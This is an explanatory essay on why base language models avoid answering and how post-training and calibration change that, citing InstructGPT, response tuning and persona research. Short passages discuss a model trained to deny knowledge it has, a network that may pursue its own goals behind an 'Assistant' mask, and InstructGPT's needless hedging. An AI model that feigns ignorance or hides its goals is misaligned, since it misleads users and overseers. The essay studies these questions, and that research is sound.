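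The table includes a result from the follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1.

| Task | Model | Correct when the output or task is common | Correct when it is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
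| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | GPT-4 | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into a common or a rare version of Pig Latin | GPT-4 | 42% | 23% |
| Decode a shift cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |

The Pig Latin row compares versions of the task. The others compare ordinary sentences with improbable strings of words.

GPT-4's mistakes fit the Bayesian account. It decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" as "their names were changed for security reasons", which is the likelier sentence. Given a message about a humanities professor encoded with a shift of 10, it wrote "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues suggest that when a model is very uncertain about the task, the input has little effect on the output, which is close to a random draw from the text to which the model assigns the highest probability, such as famous quotations.

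This suggests a link to non-answers, although neither paper counted them. All five models in the main experiments were post-trained, and the chat format had already made a reply much more likely than a new exercise. If a base model has no such format and can't make sense of the task, the most probable text after a question might easily be another question. The smaller OLMo and Llama 2 models could have helped test this, but they scored 0% on most tasks in preliminary runs, and the researchers left them out.

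Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, perhaps because it got nearly everything right. A gap reappeared on harder tests, where o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens to build acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, though it scored 99.9% on one task and 100% on the other. The o1 preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

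### Characters who would not know

A base model might also write "I don't know" because the person it is imitating wouldn't know. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described models like GPT-3 as simulators. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains the idea as meaning that a model predicting the next word stands in for whatever process produced the text. If a confused student wrote the text, an accurate continuation will be confused too.

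Marks and colleagues build on this and several other earlier accounts. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the network to an author. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows.

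Characters fit into the formula as a further division within each type of document. The forum thread in the worked example had a 0.3 chance of an answer. Suppose that a quarter of the people who reply are experts, who answer 90% of the time, and the rest are passers-by, who answer 10% of the time:

$$0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1=0.3.$$

If the prompt attributes the next post to a specialist, the share of experts might rise to 90%, which would raise the chance of an answer to 0.82, even though the document is still a forum thread. This explanation therefore mostly supplements the document-type argument. It doesn't apply to a blank line on an exam sheet, where there is no speaker.

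A base model that writes "I don't know" may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and be writing a character who doesn't. Marks and colleagues give the similar example of a character in a story who claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too.

A thought experiment in the same paper shows how a model could have information and still produce an honest-sounding denial. The model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for those questions, in which case no character lies. A base model might make the same switch without this training if the prompt reads as if it were written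 in 2020.

There is less direct evidence from base models. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base a problem about Pascal's triangle, and partway through the solution it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They present this as self-reflection, but the stage direction comes from how people write about embarrassment and is irrelevant to the mathematics. The jump in Pythia's refusals after a description of a helpful assistant also fits this explanation, since only the description of the speaker changed.

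Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that traits such as flattery and a tendency to hallucinate correspond to directions in this activity, and that adding such a direction produces the behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that a direction associated with the Assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. These findings make it plausible that a base model also represents how well informed a speaker is, but neither shows that it gives non-answers because it is portraying ignorant characters.

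Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas can explain. They describe views ranging from one in which the network is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the characters it simulates, to one in which the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

For post-trained models, the simplest view is hard to reconcile with one of their experiments. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between asking for help with a probability problem and asking for help with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads", the harmless option, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base version usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had spread to text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Sonnet 4.5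 also changed the topic every time it was given a list of instructions for making anthrax to continue, even without the chat format. The type of document can't explain this change, although it resembles genre drift, because a numbered list normally continues with its next item.

Base models raise fewer of these difficulties. Marks and colleagues note that people usually regard these models as predictors without goals, and the coin-flip results are consistent with that view.

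### Instruction data and chatbot text in the corpus

Many newer corpora contain plenty of documents in which an answer directly follows a request, because developers added them. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. The researchers hypothesize that the developers joined each question $q$ to its answer $o$ as continuous text, so that training raised $\log p(q;o)$, the log-probability of the two together.

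In the formula, such pairs are a new type of document with an answering rate close to 1. They needn't make up much of the corpus. If they are only 1% of it but are 1,000 times as likely as the rest to contain a bare mathematics question in exactly this form, they get

$$\frac{0.01\times1000}{0.01\times1000+0.99}\approx0.91$$

of the weight. The hypothesis would also explain why a conversational frame and solved examples lowered Qwen2.5-Math's scores. Both make the prompt look less like the pairs. This is a reasonable guess from the outside, and confirming it would take access to the training data.

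Chatbot text can also get into a corpus by accident when people post ChatGPT's replies online. This text may add to a base model's refusals, but LLaMA 1's refusals show that it can't fully explain them.

There is some experimental evidence that text about AI affects how a model later behaves. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text describing either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, the post-trained assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. That experiment was about good and bad conduct, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that chatbot text changes how often a model gives non-answers.

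### A model trained on exercises with answers

If training documents cause non-answers, a model trained on different documents should behave differently. The closest thing to a test is phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on synthetic text, including about 20 billion tokens in the style of textbooks, and on 6 billion tokens of human-written computer code. Without instruction tuning, the model could still follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the "exercises and answers" in the synthetic textbooks.

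They also hand-graded replies to 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive text. The number of replies graded "did not understand" is probably the closest thing in the report to a count of evasive completions.

| Model | Passed | Failed | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon 7B | 19 | 50 | 17 |

The pass counts for Llama and Falcon are 86 minus the counts for the other two grades. The three published counts for phi-1.5 add up to 85, not 86. The prompts were provocations rather than ordinary requests, and the models differ in size and design as well as data, so the smaller number for phi-1.5 is only a hint about the effect of pretraining data.

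For a closer comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model with phi-1.5's architecture on filtered web text and code. It scored below 3% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing short programs. The synthetic data in phi-1.5's training made a large difference to the score, but the score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't separate non-answers from wrong ones.

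The completions reveal more about genre. One prompt had the models continue a first-person story about a newly self-aware AI by saying what it would do first. Falcon wrote that it would try to kill everyone, then repeated its last sentence over and over. phi-1.5 wrote that it would try to understand the motives behind people's directives, then turned the story into a lesson on theory of mind that included a sentence starting with "In conclusion". Li and colleagues add that phi-1.5 typically doesn't stop properly and sometimes continues in the style of its training data.

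So phi-1.5 still drifts, but towards textbooks, as the document-type argument predicts. This case doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises, though, because a language model wrote the textbooks. If that model was a chat assistant, its tendency to answer questions may have carried over into the text, and phi-1.5 would then be an equally good example of the effect of chatbot data in the corpus.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

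The most direct test of the document-type argument would measure, for each kind of request, how often a corpus gives an answer and how often a model trained on that corpus does when sampled at a temperature of 1. If the two rates rise and fall together, including in cases where easy requests go unanswered more often than hard ones, the argument explains much of the avoidance. If the model avoids hard requests that its corpus usually answers, another factor is involved.

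Other experiments would each change one thing.

| Experiment | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Train two models on the same forum threads, with replies joined to the questions for one and separated for the other | The model with joined threads answers more bare questions, although both can answer them after a cue | Type of document |
| Ask for the birthdays of famous and obscure people in the same words | Non-answers increase as the names become more obscure | Uncertainty about content |
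| Keep the question and layout, but describe the next speaker as a beginner or an expert | The beginner says "I don't know" to questions that the expert answers correctly | Imitation of characters |
| Remove instruction data and chatbot transcripts from a corpus and train again | The new model answers fewer bare questions, and its refusals sound less like a chatbot's | Instruction data and chatbot text |

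The birthday test is the easiest to run, because McCoy and colleagues have already used the task to measure accuracy. A model can't work out a person's date of birth from a rule, so it has to have seen the date, and all five of their models did much worse on names that were improbable as text. Repeating the test on base models and counting non-answers would take little computing. An obscure name might still suggest a different kind of document, such as a family history forum instead of an encyclopedia. Adding "Date of birth:" to every prompt would help control for that. If the model then gives wrong dates for the obscure names, it probably never had the right ones, and the cue has only replaced non-answers with made-up dates.

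## How post-training made models answer

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later assistants. It is the tuned version of GPT-3 that explained the moon landing where GPT-3 listed more assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three training steps. The model first imitates replies that people wrote. People then rank several of its replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to write replies that the second one scores highly. Each step works against a different kind of non-answer, although which step counters which kind has to be partly inferred.

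### Demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies for a first training set of 12,725 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably having learned that it wouldn't follow them. Half of the replies to the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

Training raised the probability of each demonstrated reply given its prompt. A base model has to divide probability among worksheets, forum threads and worked solutions, but in the demonstrations an attempt at the task always follows the request. About 18% of the prompts called for a continuation, such as the rest of a story, and the contractors continued the text for those. A rule of never continuing the text would have failed on these prompts, so the model had to learn what each prompt was for.

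One prompt asked what a list in some Python code was for. GPT-3 answered about half the time, but in the published sample it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

The supervised model trained on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but people liked its replies better with further training. Evidently, how well the model predicted a contractor's exact words had become a poor measure of how good its replies were.

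### How a model learns to stop

Demonstrations can also teach a model where its reply ends. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), put the end token after each response in their training data. If the loss covers that token too, the usual instruction-tuning loss gains one more term:

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{end}\mid x,y).$$

Pretraining on pages of questions and answers teaches a base model to predict another question after most answers. In the tuning data, an end token follows every response, and training on that token teaches the model to stop instead of inventing the user's next message. Formats for longer conversations also put an end-of-turn token after each reply, so that the user can write the next message.

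Evaluators who trim model output, for example with stop strings, can miss the effect of this training. Ouyang and colleagues cut every output at the first line break in their automatic tests, so an invented question on the next line would not have affected the scores.

### Rankings and the reward model

For the second step, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Nine replies give 36 pairs, each with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number $r$. Its loss for one pair is

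$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over all pairs from the same prompt. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$ and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings it had never seen 69.6% of the time, not far below the 73% rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

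Contractors should rank almost any attempt at a task above a page of further assignments, so a reward model trained on their rankings should give such a page a low score. But most of the ranked replies came from supervised models, which had already learned to reply. The contractors probably saw few pages of assignments and many vague or incomplete answers, so their rankings mainly discouraged those answers.

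OpenAI gave the contractors conflicting instructions about admitting ignorance. While they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and "I don't know" is seldom the most helpful reply. But it also asked them to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the order and put truthfulness above helpfulness.

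### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the third step, the model writes a reply to a customer's prompt and receives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The PPO algorithm adjusts the model to raise this total.

The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the supervised model. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and the new model makes each of them 1.65 times as likely as the supervised model did. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the penalty is $0.02\times100\times0.5=1$ point. The new reply must therefore score at least one point higher in $r$ to make up for the penalty, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people would prefer it. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards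 strange text that happens to score well. Values of 0 and 2 for $\beta$ both gave poor results. Training for the final InstructGPT also included some ordinary pretraining text during this step, which reduced the drop in performance on standard language tests.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. The examples therefore closed part of the gap, as would be expected if some of GPT-3's failures came from treating the prompt as the wrong kind of document.

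The clearest evidence about non-answers comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues automatically scored models on it, once with six solved examples and once with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Subtracting the replies that were both true and informative from all true replies leaves those that said nothing false but were uninformative. The figures are percentages for the largest models.

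| Model | True | True and informative | True but uninformative | True but uninformative, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 3.3 | 19.6 |
| Supervised model | 51.5 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 64.6 |
| Final InstructGPT | 71.2 | 68.9 | 2.3 | 29.5 |

Training on demonstrations made uninformative replies far more common, and training on rankings made them rare again. The final model still used the stock reply when told to, but less than half as often as the supervised model, if we take the last column as a rough count. So imitation produced a model that generally answered requests but often declined factual questions, and preference training removed much of that tendency to decline.

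The automatic scoring used for the table overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, as the paper's acknowledgements mention. Reinforcement learning also started from a slightly different supervised model, trained on only two passes through the demonstrations. OpenAI's announcement combines the model sizes and gives scores of 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 for the supervised models and 0.413 for InstructGPT, a much smaller gain than the table shows.

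### Fabrication and hedging in InstructGPT

For tasks that come with a text, such as summarization, contractors also checked the outputs for information that the text didn't contain. The paper reports such fabrications in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. OpenAI's announcement, which again combines the model sizes, gives 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The two figures for InstructGPT may cover different variants of it.

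In the announcement's figures, the supervised model fabricated least. The later training steps more than doubled its rate but kept it well below GPT-3's. One reason could be length, since the demonstrations were brief and a longer reply has more room for an unsupported detail. Another could be the contractors' preference for helpfulness over truth. Neither explanation has been tested. These tasks also show little about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, because the prompt contains everything it needs.

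Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over a simple question. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin among the unknowns before saying that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspect that contractors who were supposed to reward humility rewarded hedging, and that the reward model learned this preference. They chose the prompt to illustrate the fault and didn't count how often it occurs.

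A reply like this avoids answering in a new way. InstructGPT addresses the question but postpones the answer, whereas GPT-3 might have continued with a different kind of text. Caution also did little to help with questions that had a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT described several theories about the benefits and said that hard scientific evidence was lacking. The researchers attributed this to the small number of such questions in the training data.

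### How many tokens had to change

Post-training used much less computing than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at a million billion operations per second. OpenAI suggested that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training could hardly have taught it much.

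In 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models token by token. According to Hewitt's blog post on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, about 78% of the tokens that a tuned model produced under greedy decoding were also ranked first by the base model, and about 92% were in its top three.

The models' completions are less alike than those numbers make them seem. If the differences were spread evenly, the chance of ten tokens in a row without one would be $0.777^{10}$, or about 8%. A base model generating on its own would soon choose a different token, and after one wrong token, such as a "2." that starts a second exercise, its later tokens belong to a different document. The comparison also doesn't show whether the tokens that change are easy to find. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on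 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could still take great skill.

### Training on answers without the requests

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little training a base model needs to answer requests. They used two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and a February 2024 OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data. For comparison, they also instruction-tuned each base model on LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen responses. Another language model then compared each model's replies with those of its instruction-tuned version, with scores adjusted for length. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

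Response tuning trains a model on responses alone, with the requests deleted, so nothing in this training connects a question to its answer. The untuned Llama 2 won 2.4% of comparisons, and the response-tuned version won 43.3%. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

OLMo's score barely changed after GPT-4 identified and rewrote the 99 of 1,030 responses that restated their requests, which might have given the requests away. Llama's score fell only to 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced the user and assistant markers, which might have supplied the missing connection between requests and responses.

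A further test suggests why training on responses works. The researchers checked whether a model gives the right response to a request a higher probability than a response to some other request. The base Llama did so for 80.4% of pairs, and its instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a recipe request a base model gives the right recipe a probability of $10^{-40}$, an unrelated essay $10^{-60}$ and a second recipe request $10^{-10}$. The model ranks the recipe above the essay, but in practice it will write the second request. Training on responses raises the probability of text that looks like a response, and pretraining has usually already made the right response more probable than an unrelated one.

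An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found much the same in four newer base models and had people rate the replies. With Llama 3.1 8B and the LIMA responses, raters accepted 87% of replies from the response-tuned model, 93% from the instruction-tuned model and about 5% from the base model. When people compared the two tuned models' replies directly, they called 82% of the pairs a tie, preferred the instruction-tuned model in 13% and preferred the response-tuned model in 5%. The instruction-tuned model's wins were often due to a more suitable format.

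These acceptance rates are a better estimate of how often a model answers than the win rates are, because a model that answered every question badly would win very few comparisons. Neither measure distinguishes evasive completions from poor attempts to answer. Llama 3.1's pretraining data may have contained instructions, which would make its success less surprising. The OLMo result is better evidence on that point.

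### Poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still trains the model on a wide range of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues removed that range too, by training on a single narrow task. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the instruction-tuned versions.

| Training data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
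| 571 poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The paper's introduction gives the poetry-tuned Llama's score as 23.7%, but the results list 23.7% for mathematics and 22.9% for poetry. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

A model trained only on mathematics gave a mostly normal recipe when asked for tiramisu. The recipe still showed traces of the training, such as four hash signs and a number at the end, which mark a final answer in the mathematics data. Chess was the exception. Models trained on it answered nearly everything with chess moves. The researchers suspect that the models learned to produce chess openings regardless of the prompt because the openings are so predictable.

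A model can't learn to write recipes from 571 poems, so the ability must have come from pretraining. The poems could still have taught the model that a response follows a request, because each one came after a line such as "Write a poem called" and a title. Mathematics problems and requests for code have the same structure. The chess data, which lists two players' ratings and then the moves, looks much less like a request and a response, which may also help explain why training on chess failed.

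### Three rules that make a base model answer

To see how simple the change could be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. Their adapter leaves the base model's parameters alone and multiplies its probabilities at every step:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score $s$, which multiplies the token's weight by $e^s$ before $Z(x)$ is applied.

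The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. After $i$ tokens of the response, the rule gives the end token a score of $15i/250$, which multiplies the token's weight by about 20 at 50 tokens and about 400 at 100 tokens. Hewitt explains in a blog post that base models otherwise run on because the end token becomes the most likely choice far too late.

The second rule changes the score of each of 15 tokens by a fixed amount at every position. The angle bracket and vertical bar that begin the chat markers get −4, which divides their weight by about 55 and discourages the model from writing another turn. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6. Base models used these words to refuse needlessly or to write "I don't know". "What" also gets a penalty, probably because it often begins another question. Line breaks, exclamation marks and symbols for headings and lists get a small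 bonus.

The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that the response has already used, which divides that token's weight by about 4.5. Without this rule, the model tended to write a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it.

| Version of Llama 2 | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule for stopping | 10.4% |
| Without the changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |
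| Without the penalty for repetition | 14.3% |

The rules contain no facts or task information. They mostly remove ways of not answering (running on, writing the next turn, declining and repeating), and what remains is often an answer. This is strong evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability to answer. It doesn't show that ordinary tuning works by these rules, and Hewitt thinks it probably doesn't. The researchers also chose the tokens and scores by trial and error on a small set of requests, so some of the knowledge of how to answer came from the researchers. The replies also aren't very good. The researchers consider only one of the examples printed in the paper, about kickball, to be a good answer.

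### Selecting a behaviour or teaching one

These results could mean that post-training selects a behaviour the base model already had, or that it teaches the model to do something it couldn't do before. In the document-type account, which fits the first reading, post-training makes the model favour documents in which an answer follows the question, and changes little about what the model writes within them.

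In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared them across many tasks with base versions that were given solved examples instead. Tuned models tended to do well without examples on the same tasks that their base versions did well on with them. The researchers conclude that pretraining data limits what tuned models can solve, and that the tuning data also has some influence.

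The correlation between base and tuned scores is consistent with tuning selecting among abilities the base model already had, but it would also appear if tuning taught the model something useful for every task. For example, if a base model scores 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and its tuned version scores 40, 60 and 80, the scores correlate perfectly even though the tuned version is better at every task. The correlation shows that the tasks that were harder for the base model remain harder after tuning. Testing whether tuning extended what the model can do would require tasks that the base model cannot do under any prompt.

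There is a strong case that post-training got models to answer by selecting behaviour they already had. Solved examples, poems and three fixed rules all produce answers, and it's hard to see what they could all have taught beyond "reply, then stop". The case is weaker for other changes that post-training makes. Models tuned only on responses chose less suitable formats than models also trained on the requests. Contractors' rankings changed how often InstructGPT declined to commit itself and seem to have made it prone to hedging, so their preferences shaped when it held back.

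None of the minimal experiments included long reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so they can't show what that stage adds. Lambert, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, objects to calling post-training "superficial" and points to its progress. Liu and colleagues found that base models could already solve some competition problems before any reinforcement learning.

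### Non-answers in recent recipes

Recipes from 2025 and 2026, such as those for Olmo 3 and ZAYA1-8B, often include question-and-answer or instruction data before post-training, so models start learning to answer earlier. A model trained this way may answer bare questions before any tuning, as the Qwen2.5 base models did.

Checking answers by program, as the Olmo 3 team did for parts of its mid-training data, also removes non-answers, because a blank, another question and "I don't know" all fail a check for the correct result. Verifiable-reward training discourages non-answers directly. If a model attempts a problem with probability $q$ and its attempts are right with probability $a$, its expected reward under the usual scoring of 1 or 0 is $qa$, so attempting more often raises the expected reward whenever $a$ is above zero. This scoring effectively gets rid of worksheets and invented turns,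 but it gives an honest "I don't know" the same zero and rewards lucky guesses.

Developers can put abstention back by adding examples of it. An and colleagues show that models learn such replies readily. They mixed 100 to 500 safety examples, including refusals, into the LIMA data and again trained on responses alone. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, and there was no substantial difference in how often they refused harmless ones. The refusals gave reasons that the models could match to new requests.

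"I don't know" is harder to teach this way, because whether it is the right answer depends on what the model has learned, not on the request. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that training a model on new or unfamiliar knowledge can encourage fabrication. If a contractor looks up an obscure composer's birthday and writes it into a demonstration, a model that never learned the date is trained to make dates up. If the model did learn the date, a demonstration that answers "I don't know" trains it to withhold the answer. The same examples can therefore suit one model and teach another the wrong behavior, unless the developer first tests what each has learned.

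## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, before and after post-training

A model can say "I don't know" at the right times only if it contains some information about how likely it is to be right. Its probabilities are a likely source, since they tend to be spread over more candidates when the model hasn't learned the answer. They can provide this information even if everything the model writes sounds equally certain.

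### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p.$$

If a model is calibrated, 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. If only 55 are, the model is overconfident, and if 85 are, it is underconfident. Calibration is separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

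The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with confidence 0.5 and gets 55% of them right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$.

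Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A model that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but it would be badly calibrated unless nearly all its answers were right. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

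### Three places where uncertainty can appear

In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, so the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in B. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer. Researchers therefore draw many samples and group them by meaning. If seven out of ten say Paris, two say Lyon and one says Rome, the model's confidence in Paris is about 70%. Semantic entropy, $-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$ over the groups $c$, measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0.80 here and would be zero if all ten samples agreed.

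The third place a model's confidence appears is its wording, such as "I'm not sure" or "I'm 80% certain". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities but badly calibrated in its words, or the reverse, and that users see only the words.

A base model's token probabilities and the spread of its samples can be calibrated even if its text never expresses uncertainty. In the example, one completion in five would state without qualification that the capital is Lyon. Encyclopedias don't give probabilities for their facts, so a model that imitates them well won't either.

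A base model that gives a probability of 0.35 to an evasive completion, such as another quiz question, is uncertain what kind of document it is completing, but it may still be certain of the capital. Most of the experiments on base models described below use solved examples or a label such as "Answer:" to settle what kind of text comes next. Their results apply to a base model that is already answering, and don't show whether evasive completions become more common when the model is unsure of the answer.

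### From lettered options to GPT-4

In early work, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated (*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*).

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results with larger models and a careful format. They tested four of Anthropic's pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

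Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". The largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. Choosing "none of the above" is closer to abstaining than choosing an ordinary option is, because the model has to judge that all the other options are wrong instead of only comparing them.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. Without solved examples, the probability the models assigned to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers the largest model rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall.

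In a quick test in the paper, preference-trained versions looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a model that had given two options 95% and 5% would give them about 76% and 24%. The order of the options stays the same, so on those questions the training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

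OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after. The pretrained and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams. The exam questions were not from MMLU, but the result suggests that post-training changed GPT-4's confidence much more than its knowledge.

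Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers have measured some models released soon after GPT-4. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A correction fitted afterwards brought GPT-4o's calibration error to 4.8% on MMLU and no higher on the other benchmarks, so its raw confidence, too, still contained much of the information about its accuracy.

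### Why predicting text should calibrate meanings

Pretraining rewards good predictions of tokens, so calibrated token probabilities are no great surprise. It is less obvious why a model's confidence in "Paris", however phrased, should also match its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. They treat the model as a classifier that chooses among meanings. If $B_x(z)$ is the meaning of answer $z$ to question $x$, the probability of meaning $k$ is the total for all the strings that express it:

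$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p_\theta(z\mid x).$$

Confidence is the largest of these totals.

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its favourite answer a little less likely on those questions. The part of the loss that depends on this confidence is now

$$-0.6\ln0.7-0.4\ln0.3\approx0.696.$$

At 60% confidence it would be 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

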